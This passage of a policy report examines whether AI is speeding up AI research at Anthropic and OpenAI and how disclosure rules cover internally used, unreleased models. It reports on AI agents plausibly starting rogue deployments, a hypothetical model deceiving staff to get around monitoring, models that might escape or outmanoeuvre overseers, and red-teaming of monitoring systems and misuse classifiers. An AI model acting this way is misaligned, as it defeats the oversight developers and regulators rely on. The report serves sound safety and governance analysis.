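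Zinner points out that both November conclusions can be true, since the system card is about one model and the filing is about the direction of the company's research. The filing also shows that a developer can publish a positive finding without waiting to release a model that crosses the threshold. But people who read only the newest system card would have found the opposite conclusion.

The public evidence does not settle whether the November finding was late or early, because it does not establish when Anthropic crossed the threshold. METR says only that it is plausible that the company's models had done so by 15 July, 118 days before the second amendment. If they had, and research ran at double the old pace throughout that time, Anthropic completed an extra 118 days' worth of research at the old pace before it announced a crossing. If the crossing depends on models still to come, as the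 wording of the filing suggests, the finding was early.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR's study of Anthropic does the most to separate AI's contribution from other causes. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company over eleven weeks, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR estimated that progress on Anthropic's capability index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

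That interval doesn't cover uncertainty about the method. With other reasonable choices, METR obtained figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier models were scored too low, or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The index also consists largely of tasks with clear answers, so it may be a poor guide to progress on less well-defined work.

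METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It considered other causes more important in late 2025, which fits Anthropic's April account of gains by human researchers. Lorica reports that METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic made redactions, which METR reports were meant to protect information that could help other developers move faster.

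Lifland and colleagues used METR's figures to estimate that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. Progress is 0.9 above the old rate, and 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7, which is added to the old rate of 1. This put Anthropic five months ahead of their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. With *s* at 1.7, a 42-day gap contains about 29 days of extra progress. The estimate is no more certain than METR's two inputs, one of which is explicitly a guess.

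Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below half. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but Tadepalli is concerned with the computing power researchers use for experiments. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45.

If AI multiplies research labour by four and nothing else changes, research progresses about 2.1 times as fast. If the company also quadruples its computing power for experiments, research progresses four times as fast. The extra computing power accounts for a large part of that gain, though it would have been less useful without AI to design and run the experiments.

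If AI's share of the acceleration is below half, METR's 1.9 would imply an AI-driven pace below 1.45, and less than 19 days of extra progress in a 42-day gap. But Tadepalli also argues that AI gives a company a strong reason to buy more computing power for research. If Anthropic bought more computing power because AI had made it more useful, AI helped to cause that part of the acceleration too. His lower share covers only AI's direct contribution, so it doesn't show how fast Anthropic would have moved if it had never used AI.

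A new training method can also speed up capability gains without AI having done the research behind it. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in AI capabilities around the time developers introduced reasoning models, increased reinforcement learning and let models do more computing before they answered. One of its measures, from a test that gave models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. A new method may therefore speed up gains only on the kinds of task that developers train on.

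dprkay suspects that something similar happened at Anthropic, with a large one-time jump when the company introduced the Mythos models and then a moderate acceleration from using them internally. On this reading, the trend after the jump is 1.63 times as steep as before it. Only that later change supports the critics' claim that internal use speeds up research, because staff could not have used Mythos models to produce the jump that created them.

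These estimates differ on the size of the effect, but in most of them AI accounts for part of the recent speed-up. Cotra concludes from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. That conclusion follows if the overall pace has doubled and AI is plausibly a main cause, since Anthropic's definition does not require AI to have caused the whole doubling. The conclusion is less clear if the overall pace is closer to 1.4 times what it was.

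### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's evidence is instead its record of pretraining loss, which its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that the need for shared safety measures outweighed the disadvantage of showing competitors where OpenAI stood. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. It is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next.

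GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In natural logarithms, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that average uncertainty shrank from the equivalent of 2.7 equally likely options to 2.1. That seems a small change for such a large difference in ability, which is one reason it's hard to tell from loss alone what a model will be able to do.

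*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), covers 13 models, all tested on the same hidden sample of OpenAI's own code. They fitted one line to the period before February 2026 and another to the period after. Loss fell by 0.022 a year on the first line and 0.156 a year on the second, 7.1 times as fast.

The old rate was unusually slow, so this does not mean that OpenAI's research became seven times as productive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while OpenAI improved its models through post-training and reasoning. Someone who judged progress by loss would have missed most of those gains, then seen a sudden acceleration when OpenAI's pretraining improved again.

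gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that needs little help from AI. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026, it released the results of two years of human research in one model, known as Spud, and then applied computing power that it had not yet been able to use well. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would be enough for one or more larger training runs. gw does not claim that this is certainly right, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat. It fits both the long flat period and the timing of the break, so the loss record is weak evidence that AI caused the acceleration.

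The measurement may also have problems. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into the pieces a model predicts, and scores based on different pieces may not be comparable. That change came too early to cause a break in 2026, but it could have made the earlier fall look slower than it was. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI itself admits the hidden sample is small.

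Developers can calculate a model's loss earlier than they can get most of the evidence they use now. It is available as soon as pretraining ends, before post-training has turned the model into an assistant that staff can work with. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December in response to OpenAI's.

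Pachocki has proposed that developers each commit to common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross a limit only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan supports shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss to set a limit. Loss does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, which trains models to solve scientific problems and write code. A model could therefore stay within a loss limit and still become much better at research.

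Loss would be more useful as a trigger for closer examination than as a finding in itself. An unusually large improvement would give the developer a reason to run harder tests and a short trial before giving its researchers access to the model. The developer could also tell a regulator or an outside evaluator about the improvement then. OpenAI published its loss record about nine months after METR's date for the break, and by then its researchers had already been using some of the resulting models.

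## What happens when a model is held back from release

If a developer has to report on a model only when releasing it, delaying the release also delays the report, and a model that is never released may never need one. Staff can keep using the model for research in the meantime. How soon the public learns anything then depends on rules that aren't tied to release and on what the developer chooses to publish.

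### What developers have published about unreleased models

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without a general commercial release. In the card, Anthropic followed its rule for releases of significantly more capable models, although only a few partner organisations had access. Anthropic also wanted to document the model and learn from it while developing the next models for general use.

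Anthropic stated in a footnote that its decision not to make Mythos Preview generally available did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The decision restricted customers, but staff could keep using the model. It was still not generally available in late June, four months after staff first got it. If Anthropic had been required to report only upon general release, it could have stayed silent for those four months instead of 42 days.

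SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 and that the public learned of it from a scheduled Risk Report. According to Axios, staff used the model to write code and generate data. If some of that data is used in training, an unreleased model can still affect the models customers use.

Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Model 2 had passed the checks it was given but had not finished Anthropic's usual pre-release testing. A company has little reason to finish pre-release tests on a model it won't release. But if Gizchina is right, Anthropic's staff were relying heavily on a model that had been through fewer tests than the weaker one the company was selling.

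Mowshowitz was sceptical of Risk Reports but changed his mind after the August one, because Anthropic had disclosed a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming. His new view was conditional on the company not leaving out the worst. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei acknowledging the same weakness: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

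On 7 August 2026, before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI published a provisional finding that the model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls* (2026) describes that level as the ability to find and exploit severe unknown software flaws, or to attack very secure targets, without human help. The announcement was based on tests from the previous few days, according to Li's Wall Street Journal report, *OpenAI Pauses Some Work on New AI Model Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026). OpenAI kept testing Astra but paused internal work with it that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also delayed the wider release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026).

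The public therefore had a warning about hacking 27 days before the system card, but the warning included no measure of how much Astra was speeding up OpenAI's research.

Google DeepMind's policy is the best guide to how it would handle such a model. Under that policy, a model that stayed inside the company could have neither a full assessment nor a published finding.

| Model | Internal use | First published analysis | What prompted it | If only general release had counted |
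|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | From 24 February 2026 | 7 April | Anthropic's release rule, applied to a limited release | Nothing due by late June |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | By 15 July | 14 August | Scheduled Risk Report | Nothing due |
| OpenAI's Astra | Before 7 August | 7 August, on cybersecurity | OpenAI's own choice | Early September |

### Anthropic's pause in November 2026

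On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described steps Anthropic had already taken, including a pause in the general release of new frontier models that delayed some launches. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as explaining that the company paused because its misuse classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous uses, "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require.

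CyberScoop also describes a six-week delay to the model's release. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to a pretraining run. The two kinds of delay affect research differently, because staff can still use existing models while releases are paused.

Amodei reported one restriction on internal use, saying that Anthropic had delayed the "full internal deployment of a frontier model" and limited the model's use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. The passage CyberScoop quotes does not include the model's name or any dates, so it does not show whether this was one of the models whose release Anthropic had paused.

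A paused release also postpones the system card that would normally come with it. The public would then learn about the model from the next Risk Report, unless Anthropic's 30-day rule for riskier internal models applied first. The last Risk Report came out on 14 August, so the next is due by mid-February 2027. If staff started using a model on the day of Amodei's essay, the public might wait 76 days to read about it. If they started after mid-January, a mid-February report could leave it out.

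Some outsiders may learn about a held-back model sooner and in more detail than the public does. CyberScoop reports that evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside Anthropic with access to its models similar to an employee's. They could examine a model while it is held back, even if Anthropic had published nothing about it.

### The case against delaying public release

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay written about four months after Mythos Preview entered internal use, tentatively recommends that developers not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. The essay is mainly about the danger of an AI taking power for its own ends and the danger of a small group using AI to take power.

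Part of its argument is that blocking a release comes too late. Suppose a company lets a model automate its AI research, and the model builds a more capable successor. The goals of the first model, or of the few people directing it, could determine the successor's goals. A safety test just before the successor's release would come after those goals were set.

The company might also fail to keep such a successor in-house. The model could behave well in tests, outmanoeuvre the people arguing against its release, or escape, and thieves could steal its weights. It would be extremely useful, so competition would push the company to release it.

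The essay also argues that when the best internal model is far ahead of the best public one, AI abilities can advance faster than society can understand and react to them, and the most powerful models stay in few hands. Outside safety researchers miss the chance to study better models and use them in their work. In the essay's view, giving access to a few selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, would miss most of the benefits of public release.

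Published figures only partly make up for not being able to use a model. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, and that its success rate on the hardest and vaguest coding tasks had risen by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Readers could see that abilities were rising quickly, but a teacher or a hospital manager would learn much more from trying a model on their own work.

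The argument that blocking release comes too late depends on a model that can fully automate AI research. No developer had reported such a model by the time of the essay, so the argument is a warning about later models and a weak objection to withholding Mythos Preview. It is also a better argument for earlier safeguards than for earlier release, since the lab still has a dangerous model after releasing it.

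Anthropic's August Risk Report supports the emphasis on internal use. It claims that catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment it considered is less likely to come from external use than from internal use. For that risk at least, a check triggered by release covers the less dangerous setting.

The argument about the gap already applies, since outsiders can't prepare for abilities they don't know about. But early release lets competitors use the model for their own AI research or train their models on its outputs, which is plausibly its most serious drawback, according to the essay. So early release could shorten the wait for a finding but also speed up AI progress overall. Developers could try to block customers from using a model for frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun to do.

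### Why developers hold models back

Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release mainly because people could misuse it. In Anthropic's tests, the model found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers, and it could do so on its own. Anthropic gave defenders a head start on attackers by letting only its partners use the model.

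OpenAI had similar reasons for restricting Astra. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that Astra was considerably better at hacking tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the attack on Hugging Face had made the company especially cautious. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that OpenAI planned a broad release in which only a limited group of testers could use the model's full power. This kind of release lets the public see most of what a model can do, but not the abilities that most worry its developer.

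Filters are an alternative to withholding a model, but they can fail without the developer noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* disclosed that the company's classifiers for chemical and biological misuse had had a gap for eleven months. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October the company met, ahead of schedule, a goal of finding ways around its biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounties combined. The following month, it still judged its misuse classifiers inadequate for more capable models.

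The essay accepts that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term. It describes the effect over the next one to five years as unclear, because public use reveals risks and lets more people work on defences, and argues that delay is probably harmful in the longer run. It also argues that attackers probably have a greater advantage in biology than in hacking, but that a model can refuse dangerous biology requests without hindering defenders much. Refusing hacking requests hinders defenders more, because they need many of the same skills as attackers.

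The case for holding a model back is strong for the weeks or months after a large jump in hacking ability, because defenders can fix flaws in that time. The essay offers little reason to think that earlier release would protect them better. The case weakens as the delay grows, particularly if staff are using the model to build a stronger one.

The risk of misuse can justify withholding a model, but it seldom justifies withholding findings about the model's capabilities. Knowing that a model makes AI research 30% faster doesn't help a criminal attack a hospital. Announcing an unreleased model might attract thieves or spur on competitors, so a developer could reasonably keep some details private. A company can still publish a detailed assessment without releasing the model to the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

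### What a release trigger rewards

Suppose a developer must publish an analysis of a model only if it releases the model. Release is worth *V* to the developer before accounting for this requirement, and publishing the analysis reduces that value by *C*, which includes staff time, information that helps competitors, and any embarrassment. The developer gains from release when *V* is greater than *C*, so the rule discourages release only when *V* is positive but smaller than *C*.

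A developer is unlikely to hold back a flagship product to avoid publishing a system card, because the product can earn far more than the card costs. It is much more likely to hold back an exploratory version, or a research tool that would mostly help competitors, because it can keep the research benefit without publishing a report. Requiring reports only at release therefore gives developers a reason to keep secret the models that are most valuable inside the company relative to their value as products.

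A rule that requires reporting at release generally gives labs no incentive to release early, because they would only have to report sooner. Anthropic's current policy is a small exception, because each new system card raises the level that an internal model must exceed before it needs its own analysis.

Holding a model back can also help a developer competitively if its staff keep using it. An AI analyst known as ChrisGPT told Axios in August that Anthropic would most likely reach artificial general intelligence first if other leading companies slowed down and Anthropic did not pause internally. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether a developer is delaying a release for safety or for advantage. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the November pause, though a single day's trading is weak evidence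 of what investors would reward over time.

If internal use triggered the report instead, the developer would incur *C* as soon as staff started using the model for research. Withholding the model would no longer avoid *C*, so *C* would not affect the decision about release. A company worried about misuse could delay release as long as it needed to without leaving the public uninformed. With a 30-day deadline, Anthropic would have had to publish an analysis of Mythos Preview by 26 March, 12 days before it did. The rule would matter more for a model like Model 2, whose disclosure otherwise depends on the date of the next Risk Report or on Anthropic's own judgement of the model's risks.

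The developer would now have to decide whether using the model internally is worth *C*. For a frontier model it nearly always would be, so few companies would give up the research benefit to avoid a report. They would be more tempted to describe early research as testing, or to introduce improvements in steps too small to count as a new model. A workable rule would need to define "testing" and "new model". It would also have to accept a provisional first report, because much of the evidence about a model's research ability comes from daily use.

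Amodei's position has moved in this direction. He wrote in November that Anthropic had long advocated risk assessments for commercially released models. The proposal that Lifland quotes would require one each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally. But that passage requires companies to publicly disclose serious incidents, not the assessments, so a company could complete an assessment on time while the public still waited to read it.

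## Laws and proposals for reporting on internal use

Amodei's proposal for an assessment at the start of internal use would add to existing rules. California, New York and the European Union (EU) all address internal use in their laws or guidance, but they normally require a detailed report on a particular model only when outsiders get access to it. Before then, regulators may receive summaries and general plans, but companies don't have to tell the public anything about the model itself.

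### What the three sets of rules require

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What starts the duty** | A large developer assesses catastrophic risk from internal use | Same as California | A company develops a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" |
| **How often** | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses | Every three months, or on another schedule the state accepts | Light tests at points the company chooses; full assessment and report by market release |
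| **Who reads the report** | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | An office in the Department of Financial Services, in confidence | The European Commission's AI Office |
| **Acceleration of AI research** | Not named | Not named | Named as a source of systemic risk |
| **Status in December 2026** | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary; the law behind it has been enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

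The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A company must publish a report on each new model by the day it deploys the model, and a system card can serve as that report. A company "deploys" a model only when it makes the model available to a third party, and access given mainly for development or evaluation does not count. The company therefore never has to publish this report for a model that only its staff use.

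For internal use, a large developer must instead send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk", normally every three months. It can choose another reasonable schedule by telling the office in writing. The office must limit access to staff who need to see the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish yearly reports on safety incidents, but these don't have to include anything from the summaries.

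SB 53 does not list faster AI research as a catastrophic risk. The law covers single incidents in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The model must have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. A company could include faster research in an assessment as a step towards such an incident, but the law does not require this.

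SB 53 makes some of a company's own promises enforceable. Each large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each failure to follow it. If a company put a commitment like Anthropic's 30-day rule into its framework, missing the deadline could lead to a fine. But $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. SB 53 also sets no minimum standard for the framework, as Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, so a company worried about penalties can promise less.

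New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is now very similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

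The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), is stricter than SB 53 in several respects. A company needs the state's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule. Large developers must register before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York, and must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The state office may pass summaries of internal risk to other government bodies, whereas the matching passage in SB 53 mentions only reports of incidents and from employees.

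New York's office can also write rules that add reporting or publication requirements if it decides they would help safety and transparency, so it could probably require reports on research acceleration without a new law. Federal action could prevent that. Eight days before Hochul signed the original act, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that RAISE could be a target.

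The EU's rules deal most directly with AI research, but it is less clear whether they cover internal use. The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risk from the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies a way to comply, and those that don't sign it must show compliance by other means. Signatories run light tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points that can depend on time, training compute or who has access. At a minimum, they must complete a full assessment before placing the model on the market.

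Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. These estimates go in a framework that the AI Office can read unredacted, so it could have a forecast before a signatory's staff start using the model. METR asked developers for similar forecasts in January 2025.

Delaney and colleagues note that the Code lists "capabilities to automate AI research and development" as a source of systemic risk, and that its definition of "use" includes use by the company itself. A company's report on a model must also describe how the model has helped to develop other models. That would give the AI Office information that neither state law requires, but the report is due only when the company places the model on the market.

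It is legally unsettled whether internal use can count as placing a model on the market. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) sets out the argument that it can. The AI Act's explanatory text treats a model as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, and the Act's definition of putting into service includes "own use". Staff usually use a model through coding tools or other software, so most models in serious internal use would qualify. But the argument applies to use within the EU, so a model used only in San Francisco might still fall outside the rules.

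If this reading is right, a company would have to complete its full assessment before staff started using the model for work. But Kwon and Casper expect that, for models that stay inside a company, regulators will mainly receive the general framework.

The European Commission has had enforcement powers under the EU AI Act since 2 August 2026. It can request information and access to models, require safeguards, order a model's withdrawal, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover. The Commission says it will start with technical discussions with companies and may use these powers if discussions are not enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that proposed delays to other parts of the Act would not directly affect these powers, but cites a finding that the AI Office's planned staff and budget look inadequate.

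### One model under all three sets of rules

Suppose a large developer has signed the EU Code and operates in both states. On 4 January 2027, it notifies the Commission that it is developing a model with systemic risk. Staff start using the model on 1 February, and the company releases it 13 weeks later, on 3 May. This gap is realistic, since OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before release, according to Delaney and colleagues.

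The company sends its state summaries on the last day of each calendar quarter. On 10 March, it discovers that during real work the model deceived staff to get around monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Both states count this as a critical safety incident even if nobody has been hurt.

| Date in 2027 | What is due | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | EU: the company's framework must be final, four weeks after notification | Company staff |
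| 8 February | EU: unredacted framework, if new or updated | AI Office |
| 13 March | New York: incident report | State office |
| 25 March | California: incident report | State office |
| 31 March | Both states: summary of any assessment of risk from internal use | State offices, in confidence |
| 3 May | Both states: public report on the model | Everyone |
| 3 May | EU: completed full assessment and report on the model | AI Office |
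| 30 June | Both states: next summary | State offices, in confidence |

Without the incident, the first summary that could cover the model would reach the states 58 days after staff started using it. The public would have no legal right to information about the model for 91 days. The states' wait also depends on the company's reporting calendar. If the quarterly summaries were due on 31 January and 30 April, the first one to cover the model would arrive 88 days after internal use began, three days before release. Claude Mythos Preview was in internal use for 42 days before Anthropic published its system card, so a similar model could go from first internal use to a published system card between two summaries.

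Of these documents, only the EU model report would have to cover the model's use in AI research. On the broader reading of the AI Act, that report would be due by 1 February.

### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper trace the gaps in these laws to the way governments regulate products, which assumes that a company develops a product before deploying it. A model that helps build its successor doesn't fit this sequence because it is a research project and a working tool at the same time.

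The first gap is an unclear line between exempt research and regulated deployment. The EU exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as testing before a system enters service. Kwon and Casper argue that neither exemption should cover a model used to speed up commercial AI development, but the boundary remains untested. They also point to the word "extensively" in the American state laws, which neither state defines. Those laws require a company's framework to explain how it reviews risks before using a model extensively inside the company.

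This uncertainty matters less for the quarterly summaries, which cover internal use however limited it is. Their larger loophole is that a company summarises only the assessments it has made, and its own framework largely determines when it makes them.

Governments could require a company to report on its internal use of a model when it relies on the model for important work, gives it access to sensitive systems or runs it with fewer safeguards. Regulators would depend on the company to disclose these facts. Alternatively, governments could require a report once staff have used a set amount of computing power to run the model. That would be easier to verify but might catch harmless uses and miss dangerous ones. It could work fairly well for models used to speed up research, because agents that run many experiments use a lot of computing power.

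The second gap is that fixed assessments don't suit models that keep changing. In Kwon and Casper's example, a system is assessed in January, and the company then retrains it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March it may be much more capable, even though no single change seemed important enough to report. This is a practical problem, since Anthropic adjusted Mythos Preview after its 24-hour review.

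Regulators also lack the information to know what to request. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would let the government request a developer's code and model weights, but the government would first have to know that the developer had a model covered by the bill. New York's register will identify companies but not their internal models, and the state summaries don't have to include the underlying test data.

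California's whistleblower protections could help, but the new ones in SB 53 cover only employees responsible for addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. SB 53 might not cover a researcher who noticed that a new model had doubled the team's pace, though California's general whistleblower law would still apply. RAISE has no equivalent provision.

### What companies could report instead

Delaney and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, designed a reporting standard that companies could use under all three sets of rules. A company would first ask whether an internal system posed more risk than any system it had released. The internal system could pose more risk because it was more capable, had fewer safeguards, or came from a new training method that made misalignment harder to rule out.

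The company would then check whether the new system had invalidated its existing safety case. If so, it would send the regulator an update within 14 days. If not, it would still report every three months, in case many small changes had added up to a large one. For Mythos Preview, a 14-day deadline counted from the start of internal use would have fallen on 10 March 2026, four weeks before Anthropic published the system card.

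Each report would cover the risk that a model acts harmfully on its own and the risk that an employee or contractor misuses or steals it. For both, the company would examine means, motive and opportunity. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments based on a lack of means to weaken first, because models keep getting more capable. They also want companies to present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions.

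The standard includes several measures of AI's contribution to research:

- the share of real software tasks in the company's own code that a model can complete
- computing power spent on experiments designed by AI, compared with those designed by people
- spending on running models for research, compared with researchers' salaries
- controlled comparisons of people, AI and mixed teams on the same research tasks

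A regulator would learn much more about acceleration from these than from what a state summary must include. But Delaney and colleagues use them mainly as evidence of whether a model has the means to cause harm. A company could make a sound safety case by showing that it had misbehaviour and theft under control, even if its research had doubled in speed. A regulator concerned about speed would need a separate threshold for it.

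*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) focuses on what a report should contain. It proposes covering any model that does work important to the company's AI development, even if customers can use it too. This definition is better for measuring acceleration because staff can keep using a model for research after its release.

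Their proposed disclosures fall under capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. They include scores on AI research benchmarks, the share of the company's computing power for running models that goes to those used for this work, and how long agents work without human direction. Because they recognise that companies might not accept the full list, they select four items to report first:

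- the worrying behaviour the company monitors for, and its planned response
- the ways in which internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models
- the safety measures in place
- the share of changes to the training process for frontier models that a human expert reviews, and how

The last item could reveal a lot about automation, because a falling share might mean that AI was making changes faster than people could check them. But none of the four items directly measures the pace of research, so a company could report all of them without disclosing that the pace had doubled.

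Charnock and colleagues want a report whenever internal use changes significantly, or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They prefer a separate, regular report to a section in each system card, because system cards are tied to releases and could miss research that did not contribute to the released model. They acknowledge that "significant change" needs a more concrete definition.

### Objections on security, trade secrets and cost

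A malicious employee or a misaligned model that had read the report could use details of a company's monitoring to avoid it. Delaney and colleagues would therefore put information about insider threats in a confidential annex for regulators. Charnock and colleagues say companies can usually describe their methods for training a model to behave well safely, but should share details of particular monitoring tools only with trusted evaluators and regulators. Restricting access in this way is a convincing answer for most security information, and figures on the pace of research seldom raise the problem.

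Trade secrets are harder to deal with because good measures of acceleration reveal a company's research strategy. Competitors could learn of a new training run from a shift in computing power, long before the model is released. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing less precise figures, delaying some details, and giving the rest to outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements. They point out that Anthropic published its staff's estimate of a fourfold productivity gain without disclosing how it divides its computing power. Kwon and Casper add that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and drug companies already handle commercial secrets.

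News that one company was automating its research could also push competitors to do the same. Charnock and colleagues consider this risk minimal because regulators and outside evaluators would be able to supervise developers more effectively. That is reasonable for confidential reports, but competitors can react to a public report even when supervision is good. Confidential reporting avoids this problem and can get findings to regulators sooner, but it leaves the public uninformed.

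Charnock and colleagues expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company lists its internal models and sets up a reporting process. Later reports could reuse material from system cards and the confidential state summaries. Delaney and colleagues would let companies reuse recent tests and write short reports when little had changed. These are sensible ways to save effort, but Charnock and colleagues did not estimate the staff time or money involved. They also accept that frequent deadlines could lead companies to rush their reports. The main burden may be on the time of specialists who would otherwise be testing models.

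Companies may also avoid looking for problems that they would have to disclose. Charnock and colleagues reply that confidential reviews would make disclosure less embarrassing, though regulators could still object to the findings. They also concede that outsiders can't check a report without access to the models and systems it describes.

### Assessing the company at regular intervals

In early 2026, METR assessed the overall use of AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, rather than a single model awaiting release. It designed the process to be repeated periodically. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and shared private information about internal use, monitoring and the pace of progress.

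METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but that they lacked the means to make these deployments very hard to find and shut down.

Assessment at intervals does not depend on a model being released. It suits research acceleration particularly well because the pace of research depends on all of a company's models, staff and computing power together, and a report on one model can easily miss a change in the whole. It is less useful for an immediate decision about whether to let staff use a particular new model.

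The results also arrive late. METR's report came out on 19 May, 64 days after the assessment period ended on 16 March. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the coming months, so the situation it described was probably already changing by the time the report came out. METR's review of Anthropic's claims about misalignment had a longer delay. It came out on 20 October 2026 and concerned the risk as of July. METR had seen material withheld from the public, and its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

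The companies could not veto the February-to-March report, and METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and they could redact or anonymise their private information. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships affected how hard it resisted redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its conclusions.

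### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators who work inside a company, as those from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now do at Anthropic, don't have to wait for the next assessment. In an earlier exercise with this kind of access, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to Charnock and colleagues. A regulator would have been unlikely to find them by reading a summary of those safeguards.

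Embedded evaluators could record the day staff started using a model and track its effects on the pace of research from then on. They could interview researchers before memories faded and check productivity claims against internal data. An outsider would then know about a speed-up much sooner, but the public would benefit only if the evaluators could publish promptly.

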